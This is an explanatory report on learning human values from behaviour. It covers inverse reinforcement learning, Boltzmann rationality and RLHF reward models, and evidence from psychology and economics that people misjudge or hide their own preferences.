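# Unclear and dishonest human goals as a source of error in learning values from behaviour

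## What does it mean to learn values from behaviour?

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people want or value from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety study it because writing the goal down by hand often goes wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is hard to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot that maximises some simpler quantity will often score well without making the egg people wanted.

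People leave a lot of evidence about what they want. They demonstrate a task, pick the better of two attempts, push a robot's arm aside or switch the machine off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as evidence, along with the state of a room, such as a neat row of shoes that somebody took the trouble to line up by the door. Inferring what people want from this evidence is difficult because it requires an assumption about how they turn wants into actions, and that assumption can be false when people misjudge or conceal their own goals.

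### From actions to a reward function

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation, such as "Cycle to work when it is dry, take the bus when it rains". A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it. The cyclist's might give high numbers to exercise and to arriving dry, and a low one to paying the fare. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an observed policy, or from samples of it. Economists do something similar when they infer a person's preferences from their choices, which they call revealed preferences. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that IRL extends this idea from single choices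 to long sequences.

There are two reasons to infer a reward function from behaviour, and they set different standards of success. An engineer may only want a machine that copies a skilled driver, in which case it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function matches what the driver cares about. Value learning requires a match, because the system will use the inferred values in situations where there is no driver to copy.

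Suppose the cyclist takes the bus on a dry morning. She may prefer the bus, she may have expected rain, or her bicycle may have a flat tyre. To weigh these explanations, a learning system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs turn into behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) names the three human models that most IRL algorithms use. Optimality assumes that the person always does what brings the most reward. Maximal causal entropy assumes that the person's policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Boltzmann rationality assumes that the person chooses better options more often, with the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its reward.

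Once the system has a human model, the inference is an application of Bayes' rule. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give it in this form:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

R is a candidate reward function, and each a is an action that the person took in a situation s. P(R) is the prior, the probability that the system assigns to R before it observes any behaviour. Each of the other factors comes from the human model and is the probability that someone with reward function R would do what this person did. A candidate gains probability when it makes the observed actions likely. Behaviour therefore affects the result only through the human model. If that model is wrong, only the prior could offset the error within the formula, and its influence shrinks as actions accumulate.

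### Boltzmann rationality

For a choice between two options A and B, Boltzmann rationality gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options. The number b, which most papers write as β and call the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At b = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As b grows without limit, the person always takes the option with the higher reward. In between, mistakes happen, and they happen less often when more is at stake: with b = 1, someone picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by 3.

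Suppose a system considers it equally likely that coffee is worth 1 more to a colleague than tea, or that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, and it assumes b = 1. After she chooses coffee once, the probability that she prefers coffee is 73 per cent, and after she chooses it three times, it is 95 per cent. If the system had assumed b = 0.1, the same three choices would have raised the probability only to 57 per cent, because someone who chooses almost at random gives little evidence of what she prefers.

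The formula extends to any number of options, so it can cover many kinds of evidence. When someone switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues treat the act as a choice between the robot carrying on and the robot stopping, and the system learns that the person prefers it to stop. They also offer a justification for the exponential form. If a person settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best one, many choice patterns fit that description. The Boltzmann pattern is the most random of them, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower b.

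The formula is still an odd picture of a human mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that to follow it exactly, a person would have to know the reward of every option perfectly and then err at random when acting on that knowledge. The formula does not describe someone who is unsure what an option is worth to her.

### The same formula in the training of language models

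Most people who use a chatbot have seen the results of this human model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward function fitted to people's comparisons or ratings of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF made the original ChatGPT possible and is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training.

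The people who supply the comparisons are labellers. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, which came before ChatGPT and did not involve language models, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. They marked which clip they preferred, and typically took three to five seconds to do it. The researchers treated reward as a hidden factor behind these judgments and assumed that

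P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is Boltzmann rationality for two options with b = 1. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same identification. Chess players know a close relative, the Elo rating, in which the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

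Fixing b at 1 does not limit the model here, since the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. Doubling b and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves them unchanged, as Lambert shows, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as it can. This is the Bayesian calculation without the prior, keeping only the best-fitting candidate. Lambert remarks that people usually treat reward modelling and IRL as separate subjects, although the underlying problem is the same. A doubt about how goals produce behaviour therefore applies to a labeller choosing between two chatbot answers as much as to a cyclist at a bus stop.

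### Noise and misspecification

Some labelling errors are noise, such as when a labeller's finger slips or her attention wanders. These errors have no consistent direction, and one doesn't help predict the next. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that labellers answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other.

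Noise averages out with more data. If the colleague from the earlier example really follows the Boltzmann formula with b = 1 and a reward gap of 1, ten cups may well include five teas, which would make the best estimate of the gap zero. After ten thousand cups, the estimate will normally be within a few hundredths of 1. Even a wrong value of b does limited harm in a case this simple. A system that assumed b = 2 would estimate the gap as 0.5, but it would still rank coffee above tea.

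Misspecification occurs when the human model does not allow for the true relation between goals and behaviour. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, compares it to fitting a straight line to points that lie on a curve. Even with plenty of points, the line will be wrong outside the range they came from, and points from a different range would have given a different line. Skalse and Abate formalise this. A person has a true reward function R*, and some process g turns it into behaviour. The learning system assumes a different process f and infers a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under f. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the difference between f and g.

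The clearest cases are systematic mistakes of judgment. In a well-known problem that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student with a concern for social justice. They are then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the example to criticise standard practice in RLHF, where a single fixed b treats every departure from the labeller's real preference as uniform random noise. For their tests, they built data in which the biased answer beats the correct one three times out of four. With b = 1, the two-option formula fits that ratio best when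 the wrong answer's reward is about 1.1 higher than the right one's. More labels at the same ratio would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it.

Habit has a similar effect. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model given the person's preference for a short walk still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's detour as an independent error. A system that had to infer the reward would instead count one habit as four independent pieces of evidence that the person prefers the longer route.

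How much a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the inferred values depends on the model and on how it differs from what people actually do. Skalse and Abate found that assuming Boltzmann rationality is fairly robust to such misspecification, while assuming strict optimality is very fragile. They do not expect anyone to eliminate misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Three ways in which goals mislead

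Some misspecification concerns a person's beliefs rather than their goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who sets out for a café that has already closed. A system that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that this person wanted a walk. A model of humans that allows for false beliefs could correct this mistake. This report is about errors that lie in the goals themselves.

People may not know what they want. For example, a woman takes a job in another city because she is sure she wants the larger salary, but within months she finds that living near her friends mattered more to her. Her choice suggested that she valued the money more, and she would honestly have said so if asked. The human model assumes that her actions follow from her actual reward function, but they came from her mistaken idea of it.

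A person who knows what they want may hide it. A dinner guest dislikes the stew but praises it and takes a second helping. The host, reasoning like a Boltzmann model, infers that he likes it and makes stew again next time. The guest was choosing between pleasing his host and embarrassing her, but she treated his choice as one between stew and no stew. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that the system has to guess the set of options behind many kinds of behaviour, and that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

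Finally, a person may pursue a clear goal openly, and that goal may still be a poor guide to what is good. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. An assistant that correctly inferred from his behaviour that he wants to smoke, and offered him cigarettes at odd moments, would serve him badly. They argue that not offering them would not be paternalism, because Bob's willingness to smoke under almost any circumstances does not show that he values smoking. Here the system may infer what Bob wants without any mistake, but still err by treating that want as an instruction.

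These cases can overlap. Steinhardt and Evans allow that Bob may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, and a man in denial also partly doesn't know what he wants. The division is still useful because the cases need different remedies. Time to reflect might have helped the woman with the job offer, but it would not help the guest, who needs a way to be honest without giving offence.

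### Values are never in the data

A system can check its predictions against the situations and actions in a record of behaviour, but it cannot check a reward function this way because nobody observes one. A host who believes her guest loves stew and a host who suspects the guest is being polite both correctly predict the second helping. Steinhardt notes that calling a fitted quantity a utility function does not make it one. In his example, customers buy cold drinks on warm days, but the shop records only what they drink and not the weather. A system fitted to these records may attribute the preference to another recorded feature that happens to correlate with temperature, and it will predict sales well for as long as that correlation lasts.

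An error about values therefore shows up as a failed prediction only in a situation where the right values and the wrong ones lead to different actions, such as when the guest is alone at a buffet. Even such situations may not reveal the error in Bob's case, because the theory that he values smoking makes accurate predictions across a wide range of imagined circumstances. The system also cannot simply learn a person's biases and rewards together from behaviour, according to the editor's note to Steinhardt's post, so the human model has to draw on something besides behaviour.

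## Why might people not know what they want?

If we can't tell what someone values from their behaviour alone, we can ask them, but their answer is useful only if they know. For about sixty years, psychologists have been collecting cases in which people don't. Since late 2025, several research groups have run similar tests on the kinds of judgment used to train AI systems.

### Explaining a choice

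In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. As Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), nobody gave position as a reason, and they talked instead about differences that didn't exist.

These people knew which pair they had picked but not why, and a value learner needs the reason. If a shopper says she chose the last pair for its finer knit, a system that relies on her explanation will look for finely knitted stockings. The same bias towards the rightmost option appears, more weakly, when the options really differ. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. The researchers shuffled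 the positions on screen, so each position should have been ranked first 25 per cent of the time, but the rightmost was ranked first 28.6 per cent of the time.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would defend a choice they had not made. Participants looked at photographs of two women, picked the face they found more attractive, and then held the photograph while they explained their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and after the experiment they still had not detected 70 per cent. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. This effect is called choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes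 that researchers found no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity.

Wu adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset. For four of the 20, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Workers objected to only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One worker had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

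### Noticing without saying so

People in these experiments may notice a swap without saying so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, while they looked at the picture they had supposedly chosen. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped the result in eight of 30 rounds. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants identified 84 per cent of the swapped rounds and rarely picked one that had not been swapped. Their pupils had widened at the swaps whether or not they objected. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

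The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as earlier choice-blindness studies had, and its results are less clear. The 23 participants objected to 60 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards, they could identify only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to, compared with 83 per cent for the colour photographs. Their pupils still widened at swaps they did not mention. So people may sometimes really fail to notice a swap when the options look alike, even if this happens much less often than the 2005 figures suggest.

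An older study also suggests that people retain their original judgment. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then showed each person three of their ratings shifted by three points. People missed about 41 per cent of the changes. But when they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered number in only 3 per cent of cases. However, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes like the swapped-in option more in the seconds after the choice.

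Wu replies that this challenge makes no difference to training. Companies that collect comparisons record labels, not labellers' pupils, so a labeller who spots a wrong label and keeps quiet leaves the same error in the data as one who misses it. This is true of the data, but it doesn't support the conclusion that people don't know what they prefer, because a labeller who notices the swap does know. Ordinary RLHF also doesn't swap anyone's choice before recording it. Wu's experiment does establish that labellers would be unlikely to catch a recording error, and that the reasons they write down are weak evidence of why they chose as they did.

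Grassi and colleagues found that people often know which picture they chose, but they did not test whether people know what made them choose it, so their finding does not undermine the stockings result.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Sometimes there may be no preference to report. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, summarise as people preferring A to B in a direct choice but giving B the higher score on a numerical scale. If both methods measured the same stored ranking, they should mostly agree. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking and instead form a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. Different questions bring different considerations to mind. Someone comparing two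 flats side by side may pick the cheaper one because the two rents are next to each other on the page. When she scores each flat separately, she may think more about the light and give the expensive one a higher score.

Participants in *PRISM-X* talked to four chatbots, then ranked them and scored each conversation from 0 to 100. The two methods produced the same favourite in 68.8 per cent of trials. Guessing would have produced 25 per cent, so the methods clearly have something in common. But in nearly a third of trials, a developer would have found a different favourite depending on which answer it used, even though people gave both answers in one sitting and about the same conversations.

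The wording of a request can also affect how people judge it. Ghafouri and colleagues studied people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs were rewordings of the same request. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording about maximising power output. Someone who knows little about reactors could take the second request for an efficiency plan, so some of these gaps may come from misunderstanding rather than a shifting preference.

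### Do labellers agree with themselves?

If people build preferences as they answer, they should sometimes answer the same question differently on another day. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices. Six choices came back twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features reshuffled so that people would not recognise them.

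The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Depending on the choice, they departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and least often when nearly all the features favoured one patient. These percentages are more serious than they look, because even someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would depart from their own majority only about a third of the time.

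*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. The second group had only 29 comparisons, so its result can't be distinguished from chance.

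Inconsistency on this scale does not by itself contradict Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose less consistently when the options are close in value. A labeller who picks the better answer four times in five would agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, the same as the figure above, so the formula could account for the inconsistency as noise.

Inconsistent ratings do more harm when their errors lean in one direction, because collecting more ratings then does not average the errors out. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this, because when a request deserves a score close to 100, a careless score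 has little room to be too high. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained without the inconsistent raters would be better.

### A machine that assumes the person knows

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps someone while it learns what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward,

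R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is a parameter that describes what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start of the game. The robot does not, and begins with a probability for each value that θ might have. Since the robot gains only when the human does, it has a reason to learn θ, and she has a reason to teach it.

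In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. To the human, p paperclips and q staples are together worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches her, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips whenever θ was above one half. But if θ is 0.52, she values the two items almost equally, and 50 of each would be worth 50 to her while 90 paperclips would be worth only 46.8. She does better to make one of each, provided the robot understands this as a request for 50 of each. That brings her 1 + 50 = 51 in total, compared with 92θ if she starts with two paperclips and 92(1 − θ) if she starts with two staples. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55.

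This teaching works because she knows θ. Suppose she believes θ is 0.9, but it is actually 0.3, so she would be happier with staples. She makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90 more. The 92 paperclips are worth 27.6 to her, while 92 staples would have been worth 64.4. The robot reasoned correctly from its assumptions about her, and nothing in the model gives it reason to doubt her.

Later work on CIRL kept the assumption. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, no longer require the human to act rationally, but they still treat her as "a full information agent". They rely on this assumption to solve the game with exponentially less computation, so anyone who drops it loses that speedup.

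Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that people know their own reward function. He argues that it is false and can lead to disaster if a machine takes it far enough. He imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when the AI asks whether they are sure. An AI that makes this assumption has no reason to ask anything else, so it becomes a money-maximiser.

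Armstrong would have the AI treat the answer as a rough guess. He thinks people have partial pictures of the world, with clear preferences inside each one, and that what they say they want simplifies whichever picture they have in mind. These pictures fit ordinary situations, in which money buys things and tends to bring respect. An AI that understood this would ask about situations where money doesn't bring its usual benefits. For example, it might ask whether the person would still want a fortune if they could buy nothing with it and everyone despised them. Armstrong grants that the AI may still fail to work out what the person wants, but at least it will investigate further.

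What an AI concludes from a person's answers depends heavily on what it assumes about how people state their goals. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent probability that a person values money for its own sake, and a 90 per cent probability that they value what it brings. Someone who values money for its own sake will certainly answer "money" when asked what they want, and confirm it when asked again. If the AI assumes that people know and state their real goals, it might give someone who values what money brings only a 1 per cent chance of answering "money", and a 1 per cent chance of then confirming it. By Bayes' rule, the two answers make the AI 99.9 per cent sure that the person values money for its own sake. If it instead assumes that people often say "money" as shorthand, and puts both chances at 80 per cent, the same answers leave it only 15 per cent sure, so it has good reason to ask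 another question.

### Is there a goal to find?

Further questions can uncover a goal only if the person has one. Perhaps the person who asked for money wants security for their family, and would recognise this immediately if someone suggested it. They have a goal that they could not report, or were perhaps hiding from themselves. In CIRL terms, θ exists and the human acts on a mistaken estimate of it. A learning system could treat that estimate as a second unknown, and look for situations where acting on the estimate would differ from acting on the true θ. The people who failed to notice that their ratings of faces had been altered, but still remembered the original ratings, also had original judgements that further questions could uncover.

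But the person might say "security" if the AI first asks about poverty, and "freedom" if it first asks about work. In that case the order of the questions produces the answer, and there is no value of θ to recover. A learning system would still return one. If a labeller's choices between two answers split evenly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of zero, whether she thought hard and found them equally good or never had a view.

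Ghafouri and colleagues tried to separate these cases in an earlier set of ratings by the *PRISM-X* participants and others. They took 44 cases in which someone had given an identical chatbot exchange scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference and answered because the task required it. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The sample contains only inconsistent answers, so it does not show how common either kind is among labels in general. Constructed preferences still have some value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in three contexts out of four,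 a developer can defend treating that as a weak preference for A.

A learner often cannot tell from a record of choices whether people have become less careful or clearer about what they want. Over the sessions on kidney allocation, some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. If they were tired, a learner should trust their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues found that their data fitted both explanations, and they recommend that researchers also collect people's reasons. However, the reasons people give can be wrong, as they were when Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained their choice of stockings.

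## Why do people hide what they want?

People who know exactly what they want may still have good reason to say or do something else. Their dishonest answers tend to lean towards what looks respectable, so they don't average out like noise. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared people's answers with records of what they had done. People who had done something disreputable often denied it, while people who hadn't seldom claimed that they had. In Uganda, for example, Markhof and colleagues found that 85 per cent of businesses that evaded tax did not admit it. People also claimed more respectable behaviour, such as voting, than the records showed.

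These studies concern behaviour because behaviour leaves records. Nobody keeps a register of wants, so the evidence on hidden preferences is less direct.

### Disapproval

Survey researchers call the tendency to give respectable answers social desirability bias. The obvious motive is fear of what other people will think. As Bursztyn and colleagues describe, Kleven and Bergseteren tested this after a 2019 Norwegian local election by randomly assigning people to a telephone interview or a web form. On the telephone, 4.2 per cent falsely said they had voted, compared with 2.8 per cent on the web. Only 0.3 per cent in either group falsely said they had not, so poor memory is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

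Some people overstated their voting even with no interviewer on the line. They may have doubted that the survey was private, but they may also have wanted to think of themselves as people who vote. Bursztyn and colleagues treat this concern for self-image as a separate motive, because a promise of anonymity does not remove it. A labeller who finds a cruel joke funny might rate it low even if nobody could trace the rating to her.

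### Privacy and bargaining

People also keep quiet because information can be used against them. Someone who answers honestly about drug use or an expired visa could lose a job or the right to stay in a country. Promises of anonymity are not always reliable. Lease and colleagues showed in 2013 that the supposedly anonymous worker numbers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could reveal who the workers were. Sweeney calculated in 2000 that a five-digit postcode, a sex and a date of birth could single out 87 per cent of Americans.

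People who want privacy often withhold information rather than falsify it. A man who worries about his drinking may read about it only on a library computer. A system that learns from his search history will find no sign of this worry and may infer that his drinking doesn't concern him.

Bargaining gives people a reason to hide how much they want something. Suppose a woman would pay up to £9,000 for a used car and the seller would accept £6,000. If the seller knew her limit, he could hold out for nearly all of it, so she tells him she can't go above £7,000. A shopping assistant that took this as her real limit would turn down a similar car at £8,000, which she would have been glad to buy. She has no reason to mislead an assistant that works only for her, but she has to trust that it won't pass her limit on to the seller.

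### How silence spreads

Social pressure can make people express a preference other than their own, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. A whole population can hide the same preference this way. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses preference falsification to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise.

In his model, a government stands at 0 on a scale and an opposition stands at 1. Each citizen has a private preference x somewhere between them, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and chooses a public preference y. The value of expressing y is

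V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the reputational reward for publicly taking a side, such as the company and support of others on that side, and it grows with the share of people who publicly take it. N is the value of integrity, which falls as the citizen's public position moves away from their private one. The formula leaves out what the citizen would gain from a change of government, because Kuran assumes one person's stand has a negligible effect on the outcome.

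Kuran does not specify the exact forms of R and N. In a simple version, suppose the reward for joining a side equals the share of people expected to join it, and integrity is worth 1 − |x − y|. If people expect a share S to back the opposition, then backing the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x), and backing the opposition is worth S + x. A citizen therefore backs the opposition when x + S is greater than 1.

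A country could consist of ten equal groups whose private preferences run from 0.95 down to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. Nine of the groups lean towards the opposition and the last is exactly in the middle. If everyone expects silence, S is 0, nobody's x is above 1, and all ten groups support the government in public. If people come to expect that one group in ten will speak out, only the group at 0.95 does so.

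But suppose a rumour convinces people that two groups in ten are against the government. The three groups with x above 0.8 now speak out. Once people see three groups speaking out, five do so, then nine, and finally all ten. Each silent group had been adding to the government's apparent support, which made it harder for the next group to be candid.

Private preferences stay the same in this example. A value learner that watched the country a week before the rumour would have recorded unanimous support for the government, and a week later, unanimous opposition. Interviewing ten times as many citizens before the rumour would only have made it more confident of the wrong answer.

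Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, predicted the Shah's fall in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the regime would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled one another as well as outside observers.

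The theory predicts surprise, but the surprise doesn't show how many people had been hiding their views. Some Iranians may have turned against the Shah only during the protests. The order in which his supporters deserted him is somewhat better evidence. If people cared only about reputation, they should all have switched sides once the opposition offered more of it. Some stayed loyal at great risk even after he had gone, and Kuran's model explains them as the people whose integrity would have suffered most from declaring a view they didn't hold.

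### Deceiving oneself first

People may also hide what they want from themselves. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved the ability to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar may show signs that she is lying, and she needs mental effort to keep the true story apart from the false one. Someone who believes her own story avoids both problems.

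In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that much of what people do for charity, education or medicine also serves to impress others, and that people hide this motive better when they are unaware of it. A donor may sincerely say that he only wants to help, yet give more when his name will appear on a plaque. An anonymous questionnaire wouldn't uncover his wish to impress others, because he would give the same answer. Comparing what he gives with and without the plaque might reveal it.

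Critics have questioned both the evidence for this theory and how widely it applies. Even sympathetic commentators noted that von Hippel and Trivers relied mainly on studies of processes within one person's mind, because few experiments had tested whether self-deceivers are better at fooling other people. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, accepts that self-deception can help when other people are on the lookout for lies, but he thinks psychologists apply the idea too widely. A person who deceives herself must also hold an accurate belief somewhere in her mind, whereas a job applicant who overrates his talent may simply be mistaken. Pinker also does not accept that people need inflated beliefs to motivate them. If boldness helps, a person could estimate the odds accurately and be willing to act on a lower chance of success.

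The distinction matters for value learning because a well-chosen question or a change of circumstances might draw out an accurate account of the donor's motives if his mind holds one, but there is none to draw out if he is merely wrong about himself.

### Measuring what people hide

Researchers can estimate how many people hide a preference without finding out who they are. The best-known method is the list experiment. Suppose 1,000 married people receive three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report only how many are true of them. The average is 1.40. Another 1,000 receive the same three statements plus "I would like to leave my husband or wife", and their average is 1.55. The groups were chosen at random, so the harmless statements should contribute 1.40 in both. The extra 0.15 means about 15 per cent want to leave. If only 5 per cent say so when asked directly, about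 10 per cent of the whole group are hiding it.

A woman who answers "two" does not reveal which two statements are true. Only an answer of zero or four would show whether the sensitive one is true of her, and researchers choose the harmless statements to make those answers rare.

*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) used the method to test whether anonymity is enough to make people honest. In November 2012, 2,516 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk took a survey anonymously on their own computers. About half counted how many of four harmless statements were true, then answered a sensitive question directly. The others had the sensitive statement added to their list and counted how many of the five were true. One five-statement list included "I consider myself to be heterosexual" alongside statements about childhood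 video games, legalising marijuana, voting for a pro-life candidate and remembering the day of the Challenger disaster.

| Answer | Asked directly (%) | Estimated from lists (%) | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not heterosexual | 11.3 | 18.6 | 7.3 (3.6) |
| Attracted to own sex | 13.9 | 15.3 | 1.3 (3.6) |
| Has had a same-sex experience | 17.2 | 27.4 | 10.1 (3.8) |
| Would not be happy with a gay, lesbian or bisexual manager | 16.2 | 27.0 | 10.8 (3.8) |
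| Discrimination in hiring should not be illegal | 14.4 | 24.7 | 10.3 (3.3) |
| Against legal same-sex marriage | 18.8 | 23.0 | 4.2 (3.2) |
| Against adoption by gay people | 12.9 | 18.8 | 5.9 (3.4) |
| Gay people can choose to change orientation | 22.2 | 15.2 | −7.0 (3.5) |

If nobody falsely claimed to be gay or bisexual, the first row implies that about four in ten people who were not heterosexual hid it when asked directly. This estimate is imprecise, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 14 points. The results on managers and hiring are firmer, but those on attraction, marriage and adoption could be due to chance. In the last row, people gave the supposedly embarrassing answer less often on the lists than when asked directly. Coffman and colleagues found that lists work less well when the sensitive answer is "yes", as it was in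 that row and in the question about attraction.

The same group of people hid both homosexuality and hostility to it. A learning system therefore couldn't correct their answers by assuming that everyone exaggerates their tolerance, or that everyone exaggerates how conventional they are. It would have to know, for each question, which answer people found embarrassing.

The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, so the percentages aren't representative of the country. But people also hid their discomfort in a nationally representative survey in Chile. Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, in *Measuring the Sources of Taste Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, found that respondents understated their discomfort with gay individuals by 15 to 23 points, with the widest gap on the question about supervising gay employees.

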